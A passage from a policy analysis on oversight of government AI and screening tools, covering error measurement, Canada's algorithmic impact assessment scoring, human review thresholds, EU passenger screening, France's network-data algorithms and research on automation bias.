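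When targets are rare, it is hard to measure how many the tool misses. Suppose the agency has records of only 30 travellers who were carrying weapons, and the tool ranks all 30 near the top. A tool that misses one carrier in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). To rule out a miss rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, the agency would need about 300 known cases and no misses. Few agencies will have that many, so the assessment should give the number of test cases next to every error rate.

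Extensive testing before release can still miss a serious error. In June 2022, Canada's border agency released a new version of ArriveCAN, an app that travellers used to submit vaccination details. Staff had run over 1,800 test cases on that version, and another 2,700 to check that existing functions still worked. But if Apple users saved a partly completed form and returned to it later, the app never calculated whether they were exempt from quarantine and left the answer at its default, "false". About 10,200 people were wrongly told to quarantine, under threat of a fine of up to $5,000, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). Border officers could not notice the error because their own software calculated exemptions separately and correctly showed these travellers as exempt.

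The border agency argued that nobody can find every error before a release. The commissioner agreed, but expected an agency to identify the errors that would hurt people most and test rigorously for their possible causes. Saving a form and returning to it was common. The agency had also thought of the risk, because at least two months before the release its online contact form listed wrongful quarantine notices as a reason for getting in touch. The commissioner found that the agency had broken the accuracy requirement in Canada's Privacy Act.

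To apply this advice to the traveller tool, testers start with the worst outcomes, such as armed officers searching a harmless family because of mistaken identity, or a known gunman receiving a low score because of a spelling variant. They then work backwards to the inputs that could cause those outcomes.

### Recording the errors and who accepts them

A single accuracy figure is of little use when targets are rare, so the agency should record false positives and missed targets separately, at the score where officers would begin to act, and break both down by group. If the tool screens a million harmless travellers a year, a 1% false positive rate means it wrongly flags 10,000 people. Whoever approves the tool should see that number as well as the percentage. The review threshold then determines how many of those flags a person must check.

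The Framework required an independent evaluation "to the extent practicable" by someone not directly involved in developing the system. The agency's own chief AI officer could do it, although that officer also had to promote AI. Canada asks for reviewers from outside the project. For the riskiest tools, its list of possible sources of experts includes the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. The Establishment's staff have security clearances, so secrecy alone need not rule out a review from outside the agency that owns the tool.

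Someone with the authority to refuse the tool then has to accept the remaining risk in writing. Under the Framework, an agency was not supposed to use AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. The record has to name the person who made the decision, because an inspector general can ask a deputy director why a 1% error rate seemed acceptable, but will learn less from a record showing only that "the programme" approved it.

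### When to assess again

An assessment describes one version of a tool in one use. Canada requires departments to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada guide lists changes that make an older system count as new, such as better analytical capabilities, a different population or a transfer to another department. Security patches and a move to a different server do not count, and neither does retraining that does not "significantly" affect how a model works.

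Whether a change leads to a new assessment depends largely on who decides which changes are significant. A supplier can replace the language model behind a summary tool without changing anything the analyst sees, and a retrained traveller-screening tool may start ranking people from a particular town much higher. In two and a half years, ArriveCAN had 177 releases after its first, far too many for a full assessment each time. A practical compromise is to test every update on a fixed set of cases and require a new assessment if the error rates change by more than an agreed amount. The agency should set that amount before the first update, while nobody is waiting for the new version. A new use should require a new assessment even if the software is identical, because scores that were good enough to choose whom to question may not be good enough to choose whom to arrest.

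### Canada's scoring tool

Canadian officials answer a questionnaire, and their score determines the level of impact. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The answers about risk produce the raw impact score. Those about mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, privacy and audit trails, produce a separate mitigation score. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if officials earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The duties below are from the directive's 2023 text.

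| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
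| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, departments must also tell the public that they use the system and publish the expert review or a summary of it. According to the Government of Canada (2025), reviewers are supposed to check both the assessment and its supporting documents, so officials' own answers are not always final.

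No score rules a tool out, since even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. Under the American Framework, agencies were at least supposed to stop at a certain point. The need for ministers' approval is a real obstacle, but the department would already have built or bought the system by the time they considered its request.

### Scoring the traveller tool

Suppose officials complete the questionnaire for the traveller tool. The maximum scores here are Canada's, and the tool's own scores are invented.

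| Area | Questions | Maximum | Traveller tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III. The officials have 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, which is too few for a deduction. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, staff must take courses, and the head of the department must approve the tool.

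Now suppose they consult one more outside group, which changes that answer from no to yes and earns them a point. Their mitigation score is now 62, or just over 80%. The tool deducts 15% of 90, leaving 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum and therefore Level II. The directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve it, even though the software, its error rates and the travellers are the same.

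The 15% deduction can move any project with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. Some deduction is reasonable, because it gives departments a reason to add safeguards and a tool with good safeguards is less dangerous. But a project gets the same 15% whether its points came from better data or from more meetings, and the lower level then allows it to drop other safeguards. An overseer who sees a mitigation score just above the 80% line should look closely at the last few mitigation answers.

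Not knowing an answer can also lower the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, although some questions have an "unsure" option that asks for an explanation. On other questions, a department that knows little about a purchased model can score lower than one that investigated the same model and found problems. For an intelligence agency buying a model from a secretive supplier, it would be more sensible to treat an unknown answer as the worst one until someone finds out.

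The questionnaire's risk questions, listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), also omit the system's error rate, the most important number for the traveller tool. Officials must estimate how badly an error would affect someone the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and state whether they have compared the system's performance across groups. A version with a 1% false positive rate and one with a 20% rate could receive the same score.

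Scores from different years are not comparable. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 and 46, so a raw score of 66, now Level II, would have been Level III. The questions have also changed. Officials at the secretariat call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

### How assessments have performed

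Departments had published only 18 assessments by about mid-2024, five years after the directive took effect, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Dividing that by the 409 systems on the register would not give a compliance rate, because the register includes tools that have no part in decisions about people, and 44% of its entries were still in development. To calculate the rate, an outsider would need to know how many systems the directive covers, and no public list gives that number.

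Publishing an assessment makes some useful checks possible. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department, describes software that sorts work permit applications and can find applicants eligible. The assessment shows the points for each answer, so a reader can see how the total was reached and dispute an answer. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the department told parliament that it had published more assessments than any other federal body and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It did not describe how anyone had checked, which makes the record less reassuring.

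Low scores deserve as much attention as high ones. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers software that helps process employment insurance claims by finding those where a recalculation would change nothing. The software received a raw score of 30 and was placed at Level I, which requires no expert review or public notice. Officers recalculate if the claimant asks about the file, which is reasonable protection for someone waiting for money. A similar safeguard would not work for a tool that filters out intercepted conversations, because nobody would know to ask about them.

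ArriveCAN also had an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which officials released in October 2021, according to the Open Government Portal. It covered the automated scanning of vaccination certificates. The failure eight months later was in the part of the app that decided who was exempt from quarantine. Someone checking whether the government had assessed ArriveCAN would have found an assessment that didn't cover this part.

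The Netherlands Court of Audit examined a group of government algorithms in 2022 and found that most fell short of its basic requirements. Its wider review in 2024 found that the responsible bodies had not assessed the risks of many AI systems. Dutch officials have also piloted an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that public bodies share these assessments more, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. Sharing reduces the work of assessing the software, but each body still has to assess its own data and population.

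New York City requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who searched employers' websites for these audits found very few. They could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough role in hiring for the audit rule to apply. Intelligence agencies decide which of their own tools need assessment in much the same way, so an overseer who counts only completed assessments will have the same difficulty. The FBI was found to be running nine high-impact uses without completed risk management only because the bureau itself had classed them as high-impact.

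### Box-ticking and real changes

Critics say that officials fill in assessments to satisfy a rule and then do what they had already planned. There is good evidence for part of this. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of assessment, includes several studies which found that officials did them after the main policy decisions. Das and colleagues warn that disclosure can become "a performative compliance exercise". They found that entries in the Canadian register rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and that many do not mention uncertainty. They studied what departments wrote, so they cannot establish how well the staff were trained.

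Officials also lacked a standard to meet. A witness who had worked on the Canadian directive told parliament that departments wanted to know "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. Without a standard, a department can answer every question honestly and still not know whether a 5% error rate is acceptable. The testing benchmarks that Congress has ordered for US intelligence agencies could help, at least for common tasks such as translation.

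The Canadian government has tightened some of its rules in response to criticism. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* (Reevely, 2021) reported on an unpublished internal review that called the Directive on Automated Decision Making too narrow. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later proposed making departments publish assessments before a system goes live, and the directive now requires this. These changes improved the procedure, but they are not evidence that an assessment made any particular tool safer.

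Direct evidence of that is scarce, partly because of how Canada publishes its assessments. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, but they publish only the later version. If the first assessment led officials to drop a dubious data source or add a human decision, the published one describes only the improved system. The immigration department's work permit software may be an example, since its title refers only to "positive" eligibility decisions. An assessment may have persuaded officials not to let the software refuse people, or they may never have planned to let it.

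A completed assessment shows that named people answered certain questions by a certain date, so if something goes wrong, they cannot claim that nobody had raised the risk. But their answers may have been false, and the tool may no longer work as it did in the tests. The overseer of an intelligence agency can learn more by asking for both versions of an assessment, the test results behind them and a list of tools that the agency changed or rejected. If an agency has assessed a hundred tools and changed none, its assessments are probably a formality.

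Secrecy makes it harder for the public to see these assessments, but agencies can still publish some of them. Canada exempts national security systems from its directive, yet in its guide the Government of Canada urges departments to comply wherever this would not harm national security and notes that they can sometimes publish an assessment. The Open Government Portal includes the Canada Border Services Agency's assessment of a remote reporting app that uses facial recognition. The agency has also published its *Privacy impact assessment summary for Immigration National Security Screening Program*, which covers its exchange of data with the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. An American intelligence agency could likewise publish an assessment of a translation model without revealing whose conversations it translates.

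## Deciding when a person must review

After approving a tool, an agency must decide which of its outputs a person has to check before anyone acts on them. The tool saves little time if staff check every output, but mistakes in unchecked outputs go directly into decisions about people. US intelligence agencies mostly decide this themselves, because Directive 505 lets analysts reject a tool's findings but doesn't specify when they must review them.

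A usable rule specifies what triggers a review, who does it and what they must open. It must also specify what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If such cases go ahead by default, a backlog means that many are approved without review.

### What a score threshold costs

The simplest rule is that a person reviews everything the tool scores above a set number. The agency can raise or lower that number without changing the tool.

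Suppose the agency tracing buyers for a foreign missile programme runs a tool over the payment records of 1,000,000 people, one record each, and 100 of them are buyers. At one setting, the tool flags 90% of the buyers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false positives (1% of 999,900), so its precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or 0.9%. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take one analyst about 1,680 hours, roughly a working year. At a stricter setting, the same tool flags 70% of the buyers and 0.1% of everyone else.

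| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Buyers missed | 10 | 30 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Review time | about 1,680 hours | about 180 hours |
| Review time per buyer found | 19 hours | 2.5 hours |

Even the stricter setting wrongly flags 14 people for every buyer it finds, mainly because buyers are so rare. If 10,000 of the million people were buyers, the looser setting would produce 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, and its precision would be close to 50%.

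Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one finds 20 more buyers but adds about 9,000 wrong flags and 1,500 hours of work. That is about 450 wrongly flagged people and 75 hours for each extra buyer. Whether this is justified depends on what a missed buyer could do, what a wrongly flagged person goes through, and what else the analysts could do with the time. An agency might accept it to find someone planning a bombing but not to find someone evading customs duty. Engineers can work out the numbers, but no calculation can determine which setting is right, so the official who accepted the tool's remaining risk in the impact assessment should choose the setting and record the reasons.

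Available staff time matters as much as the setting. Suppose the agency chooses the looser setting to avoid missing those 20 extra buyers, but has only 500 hours for the review. Its analysts get through 3,000 of the 10,089 flags, so most go unread even though the low threshold can look cautious. If they review flags in order of arrival, they can expect to find about 27 buyers. With the stricter setting, they would have found 70 in 180 hours. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first avoids this loss.

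One compromise between the two settings is for analysts to spend one minute on each of the 10,089 flags, discard four in five, and spend ten minutes on each of the rest. That would take about 500 hours. If analysts wrongly discarded one buyer in ten during the first check, the agency would still find 81. All these figures assume that a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case always gets it right, which is optimistic.

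Staff can avoid a score threshold without changing it. If a tool adds up evidence about a person, an analyst who runs that person's telephone and email address as separate subjects may get two low scores where the combined record would have produced a high one. Staff can also label the output a "priority ranking" and argue that a rule about scores does not apply to it. A model update can accidentally have the same effect, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different afterwards. It therefore helps to record the number of flags the agency expects as well as the threshold score. If the weekly total falls from 1,000 to 300 after an update, someone should find out why.

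A rule that sends only high scores to a person also misses cases wrongly scored low, such as an urgent call to the FBI's tip line.

### Other triggers

A rule can require review when a job affects more than a set number of people. A badly chosen search term does more damage in a batch of 5,000 names than in a batch of five, and staff can count names without judging their content. The FBI used this kind of trigger when it required approval for batches of 100 or more queries. But an analyst can run 1,000 names without approval by splitting them into eleven batches of 99 or fewer. The analyst may not be trying to avoid review, since staff whose system times out on large jobs will run small ones anyway. The agency can close most of the gap by applying the threshold to the total a team runs for the same case in a week.

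An agency that sets a numerical threshold for human review also has to decide what to count. The number of people whose data comes back is a better measure than the number of queries, because a single search for a company's email domain can return messages from thousands of employees. Any threshold based on counts will miss a search that badly harms one person, such as an analyst looking up a former partner.

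Some rules depend on who is being monitored. Monitoring a journalist can expose sources, and monitoring a lawyer can expose what clients said in confidence, so a mistake also harms people who aren't under surveillance. France controls surveillance of certain "protected professions" more strictly. CNCTR (2025), the country's independent commission for overseeing surveillance, lists a 2022 study on the subject. In the United States, the rules usually depend on whether someone is a U.S. person.

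This kind of trigger works only if the agency knows who it is looking at. A telephone number does not show its owner's job or nationality. An analyst can leave the fields for these details blank, assume the person is foreign, or search for a journalist's assistant instead of the journalist. The agency could require staff to establish the person's status first, but that may mean collecting more data about someone who turns out to be of no interest. A reasonable compromise is to let analysts start work on an unknown person but require a check before the name goes into a report.

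Another approach is to tie review to how the tool's output will be used. A rough translation that an analyst reads and forgets needs less checking than one that puts somebody on a watch list. The 2024 Framework did this with its high-impact category, and Canada does it by requiring a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This approach concentrates review where errors do the most harm. But agencies rarely take a serious step all at once. For example, a tool marks a man as a possible buyer, an analyst adds him to a list "for information", the agency shares the list with an ally, and the ally's border police take him off a train. At each stage, staff can say in good faith that they were only passing on a lead and that somebody else would decide.

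Overseers should check what usually happens after the tool marks someone. If border officers search 95 of every 100 travellers it marks, the mark in practice determines who is searched, however it is described in the manual. Overseers can calculate that share from records of officers' actions.

The last common trigger is the model's uncertainty, such as when a translation model flags doubtful sentences. This is probably the most efficient use of a reviewer's time if the flags are reliable, so the agency has to test them. About 90% of the sentences a model rates as 90% likely to be correct should be correct, and the test should use the slang, dialects and bad recordings the agency deals with. A model can still give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and this trigger won't send that answer to a reviewer.

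The warning marks also get lost if one tool passes its output to the next without them. Staff can remove them too, by setting a tool to answer only "yes" or "no" or by feeding it a long conversation in short pieces. A piece may look clear on its own even though its meaning depends on a joke made ten minutes earlier.

Since each trigger misses something, an agency will usually need several. For the tool that looks for missile-part buyers, the rule might be:

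- An analyst opens the payment records behind every score above the threshold before naming the person in a report.
- A second analyst does the same before the name goes to another agency or a foreign government.
- A lawyer approves any search aimed at a journalist, lawyer or legislator.
- A lawyer also approves searches for one case that together return data on more than 100 people in a week.
- Each month, compliance staff check a random sample of jobs that triggered no review.

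The sample is meant to catch splitting and mislabelling. If staff have wrongly labelled 5% of the unreviewed jobs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The sample will only help if the checkers can see the whole case, because when work is split into eleven small batches, each batch looks proper by itself.

### Passenger screening in the European Union

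The European Union has used a rule of this kind on a large scale for years. Airlines hold a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, payment method, contact information and baggage. Under a 2016 directive, they send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state, normally 24 to 48 hours before departure. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), the units use software to compare every passenger with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which are combinations of warning signs. These signs can include booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use, choosing a route that is both longer and more expensive than necessary, or packing luggage that does not fit the length of the trip.

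A member of the unit must confirm or discard every match, however strong or weak, so that nobody faces extra checks at the airport based on the software's output alone. By 2020, all participating member states had put this duty into national law.

In 2019, the software picked out 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Reviewers discarded about 84% of matches in 2018 and 81% in 2019. These figures come from the system's early days, and current ones may be quite different. At the 2019 rate, a country with ten million passengers a year would have about 160 matches a day to review, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each.

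The European Commission presents the small percentages as evidence that the system is well targeted and leaves most travellers alone. The digital rights network EDRi draws the opposite conclusion from much the same data in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*. It notes that five out of six of the people the software flags are wrongly identified, and argues that this alone makes the software unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime.

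Neither argument is complete. A tool can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong, provided the review is quick and does little harm to wrongly flagged passengers. A clerk who compares two dates of birth and closes the file does a passenger much less harm than a police search would. But we cannot tell from the figures for matches and referrals how many of the 1,100 people referred had done anything wrong, or how many traffickers were among the 994,100 people the software did not flag. The Commission goes too far when it writes that manual review "ensures the elimination" of false positives, because the discarded matches are evidence only that reviewers remove many errors, not that the remaining matches are correct.

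The percentages also combine two different kinds of review. When the software matches a passenger to a wanted person, the reviewer mostly has to establish whether they are the same person, and a passport number may settle it. When the software matches a passenger to a pattern, there may be no fact to look up, and the reviewer has to judge whether an odd route and a large suitcase justify suspicion. An agency would tell its overseers much more by publishing separate survival rates for the two kinds of match.

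The system came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after a Belgian human rights group challenged the national law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It knew the rate of false matches was high but did not treat this as a reason to strike the directive down. It reasoned that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human checks working properly, so a lot depends on a few minutes of a reviewer's attention.

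The court therefore set conditions for the review. Member states must give their units clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match holds up, so that the result does not depend on which officer reviews it. Authorities must also give affected people enough information to understand how the criteria work and decide whether to go to court. The court also limited the number of people screened. States may apply the system to flights within the EU only where strictly necessary, and to all of those flights only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

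In the same ruling, the court held that the directive's call for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting. The court also objected that the opacity of AI might make it "impossible to understand the reason" for a match, and a passenger who cannot learn the reason has no effective way to challenge the match. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes both passages.

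It is debatable how much machine learning this still allows. A unit could train a model on old bookings, freeze it, and have a person approve each new version, so that nothing changed without human review. That would seem to meet the first objection, but it would not meet the second if the frozen model were too complicated for anyone to explain. The reviewer would then be no better able than the passenger to understand the result, because a score of 0.83 alone gives a reviewer nothing specific to confirm or reject.

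The directive bans units from processing data that reveals a passenger's race, religion, health or political opinions, and from basing criteria on these characteristics. Another system might instead have a person review such uses. National authorities told the Commission that their systems filter out such data, which makes criteria based on it impossible. This is a stronger safeguard than a lawyer's signature, but once a unit has deleted the sensitive data, it cannot easily check whether its criteria flag one ethnic group more often than others. That may happen, for example, when a criterion refers to a route or travel agency used mostly by that group. The Commission found that four member states had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria.

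### France's algorithms on network data

In France, the human decision comes earlier, before the intelligence service knows whom the software has found. Since 2015, French law has allowed a technique called "the algorithm", in which software searches connection data on telecommunications networks for behaviour that might reveal a threat. Connection data records who contacted whom and when, but not the content. The searches are not aimed at any known person, and the oversight commission, the CNCTR, calls the technique an exception to the principle of targeted surveillance.

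Jourda (2026), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, describes the procedure:

1. One of six specialised intelligence services asks for an algorithm to detect a certain kind of threat.
2. The interministerial control group (GIC), a separate body under the prime minister, develops it. Design takes about eighteen months, and in practice the CNCTR takes part.
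3. The CNCTR gives an opinion, and the prime minister authorises the algorithm for two months. Renewals last four months.
4. The GIC runs the algorithm and immediately destroys the data that produce no alert.
5. For each alert, the prime minister must give a second authorisation, after another opinion from the CNCTR, before the service can learn who is involved.
6. The service has 60 days to use the data, after which the data must go.

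The fifth step works because the GIC is separate from the services. A speaker told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the GIC builds each algorithm in-house and must keep to the parameters and purposes the prime minister authorised. The service that wants the answer never handles the raw data, so it cannot look up an interesting case while the paperwork is pending.

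According to Jourda, the main purpose of the second authorisation is to control how many alerts the software generates. If an algorithm malfunctioned and flagged 10,000 people, the service would still not have their names, and the prime minister's office and the CNCTR would see from the sudden pile of requests that something had gone wrong. In most agencies, the same malfunction would just give analysts a longer queue. The service must also report the number of detections and analyse their relevance each time it requests a renewal, so overseers get something close to a precision figure every few months.

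A procedure this heavy works only when there are few alerts and few tools. France has put eight algorithms into service since 2017, and six were still running in 2026. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) gives the same figure of six, and reported in June that the government had sent parliament a review of their use against terrorism. The parliamentary intelligence delegation, whose findings Jourda quotes, considers the technique useful but says that not all the algorithms have produced the expected results. It thinks firm conclusions would be premature because the algorithms take so long to calibrate.

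The CNCTR reports that it gave 447 unfavourable opinions in 2025, or 0.4% of the total, compared with 1,330, or 2%, in 2016. These figures cover every surveillance technique, not just algorithms. Such a low refusal rate could mean that the services have learned what the commission will accept, or that the commission has become too easy to satisfy. For algorithms, a further explanation is that the commission helps to shape each one during design, so it can raise most of its objections before there is a formal request to refuse. The drawback is that it later has to judge a design it has influenced.

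The same figures suggest the commission is short of time. If 447 opinions were 0.4% of the total, it dealt with about 110,000 requests that year, with nine members and 22 staff. That is about 5,000 requests per staff member, and the staff also carry out checks after the event. The commission's president told Jourda that it was already at capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse.

The French parliament first allowed algorithms only against terrorism. In 2021 it let them analyse full web addresses (URLs), and in 2024 it temporarily allowed their use against foreign interference and threats to national defence. It tried to add organised crime in 2025, but on 12 June the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down that extension and the existing power to analyse URLs. A URL can reveal what someone searched for or read, so it is much closer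 to content than a telephone number is. The council objected that parliament had allowed URL analysis across entire networks without limiting which addresses the software could examine.

The council's official commentary adds that parliament must set such limits itself and cannot leave the protection to the CNCTR's checks alone. The second authorisation protects the people the algorithm flags, but by then the software has examined everyone else's browsing. More generally, a review threshold limits what officials do with the results but not which data the software examines.

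In April 2026 the government proposed restoring both powers with more safeguards. Its bill would let algorithms use only three kinds of URL: those leading to material about the threat, such as a terrorist group's website; those leading to resources, where there are serious reasons to think people use them for the threat; and those with technical features that reveal a targeted threat, such as a known method of cyberattack. The power to look for organised crime would expire on 1 July 2029. The president promulgated the resulting law, the Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), ten days after the Constitutional Council ruled on it. The text could still change after the Senate committee reported in May, so the promulgated law may differ from the bill described here.

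One argument over the bill is useful to anyone writing a threshold rule. It was about what should happen if the CNCTR did not give its opinion in time. Under the law as it stood, the opinion counted as given after 72 hours and the prime minister could go ahead. In practice, the commission did not meet that deadline for algorithms because they are so complicated. The bill gave it 30 days for a new algorithm, or 45 if the algorithm used URLs. If the commission still had not answered, nobody could run the algorithm until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had ruled. For renewals, however, silence would still count as an opinion. The government proposed a 72-hour deadline for these, which the Senate committee extended to seven days.

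That difference gives a service a reason to present a changed algorithm as a renewal, so the other argument was about which changes make an algorithm new. The lower house wanted the full procedure whenever the design parameters were not "strictly identical" and showed an "important" modification. The government worried that this would cover every small adjustment. Jourda shared the concern, because an algorithm that looks for cyberattacks needs new web addresses whenever the attackers change theirs, and a 45-day wait would make it useless. Her committee deleted the clause and left the CNCTR to judge each change individually. Under existing practice, minor changes, such as an updated list of telephone numbers, only require notifying the CNCTR. Larger changes need a new opinion, and adding a new purpose counts as a new algorithm.

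The Senate's approach is more workable, and the party with an interest in calling a change minor does not make the final decision. Its weakness is that small changes can add up. Adding five numbers to a list is a minor update, but adding 5,000, or five a day for three years, is much less so. The CNCTR learns of every modification, so it could compare each version with the one the prime minister originally approved, but with 22 staff it may not have time to do that very often.

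### What an overseer can check

With good records, an overseer can verify that flagged cases reached a person by matching each flag to a review, and each report, search or referral to an earlier review. An action with no earlier review is a clear breach, and finding one takes no expertise in AI. Review times give a rough warning of haste. If analysts cleared all 10,089 flags from the looser setting in 200 hours, they spent little more than a minute on each, on average. But an analyst can spend ten minutes on a case and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the record of a completed review won't show the mistake.

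Cases below the threshold are harder to check because no one has reviewed them. At the stricter setting, 30 buyers remain among 998,930 unflagged people, or one in about 33,000. An inspector who drew 1,000 of those records at random and spent ten minutes on each would have a 97% chance of finding no buyers. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to examine nearly 100,000 records, which would take more than 16,000 hours. If an agency samples the unflagged records and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that the tool missed no one.

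Sampling just below the line works much better. In the example, about 9,000 people score between the two settings, and 20 of them are buyers. A random sample of 1,000 from that group would include at least one buyer about 90% of the time and would take the same 167 hours of work. It would give the overseer some idea of what the agency loses by choosing the stricter setting, but it would still miss the ten buyers whom the tool scores as completely ordinary.

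The agency may learn about those ten only when they turn up some other way, such as through an informant or an arrest. If it has kept the data, it can then look up how the tool scored them and why. European Passenger Information Units could do this under the directive, which let them store records for five years, with names masked after six months. They also used old bookings to test new criteria. This meant keeping travel records on millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and the CJEU ruled in 2022 that states could not keep all passengers' data for that long without distinguishing among them. In France, the GIC immediately destroys data that produce no alert, so there is no store of innocent people's connections for anyone to misuse. But this also means that when a missed attacker is caught, nobody can check how the algorithm handled their data, so the CNCTR can measure what an algorithm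 misses only by running test cases through it.

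## Making human review more than a formality

An agency can have a person review every result its tool produces and still catch very few of the mistakes. Suppose the analyst tracing buyers for the missile programme must confirm or reject each name the tool flags. In one day, the analyst processes 200 names and confirms 199. The agency has followed its review rule whether the analyst studied the payment records or just kept clicking "confirm".

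### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who checks two hundred flags in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is too little time to open the payment records and compare them with anything else.

The analyst reviewing a tool's output may not have the records behind it. An analyst who sees only a name, a score and a short explanation can judge whether the explanation sounds sensible, but not whether the tool attached someone else's payments to that name.

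Even with time and evidence, people check less carefully once a tool has been right many times in a row. This automation bias is partly reasonable, since someone who redoes all the tool's work saves no time. A better tool can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

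Rejecting a flag can also be riskier for the analyst than confirming it. If the analyst clears a man who turns out to be supplying the missile programme, everyone can see who overruled the tool. If the analyst wrongly confirms a flag, the man may never find out, and the analyst can point out that the tool had flagged him. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. Overruling a tool probably feels more like an action than agreeing with it, though this is an inference from the research, not a finding.

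Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. By contrast, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that Patriot missile units contributed to two fatal accidents in 2003 partly because they relied on automated settings by default. An agency that only tells its reviewers to be more suspicious may therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

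### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. They gave their own answer first, and in most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing" or was still being tested.

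Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. People who got every practice picture right also changed their answers less often than those who got none right. A change could correct a mistake or cause one, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

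In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to answer the question. When the AI was wrong, the civilians switched to its answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for a less-tested one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

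The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the civilians. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The estimates adjust for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when people had much more experience of AI.

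Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The study counts 2,108 trials, roughly the number expected if it included every AI recommendation in the easier rounds, even those that matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start had no reason to change their answer, but would then count as having rejected the advice.

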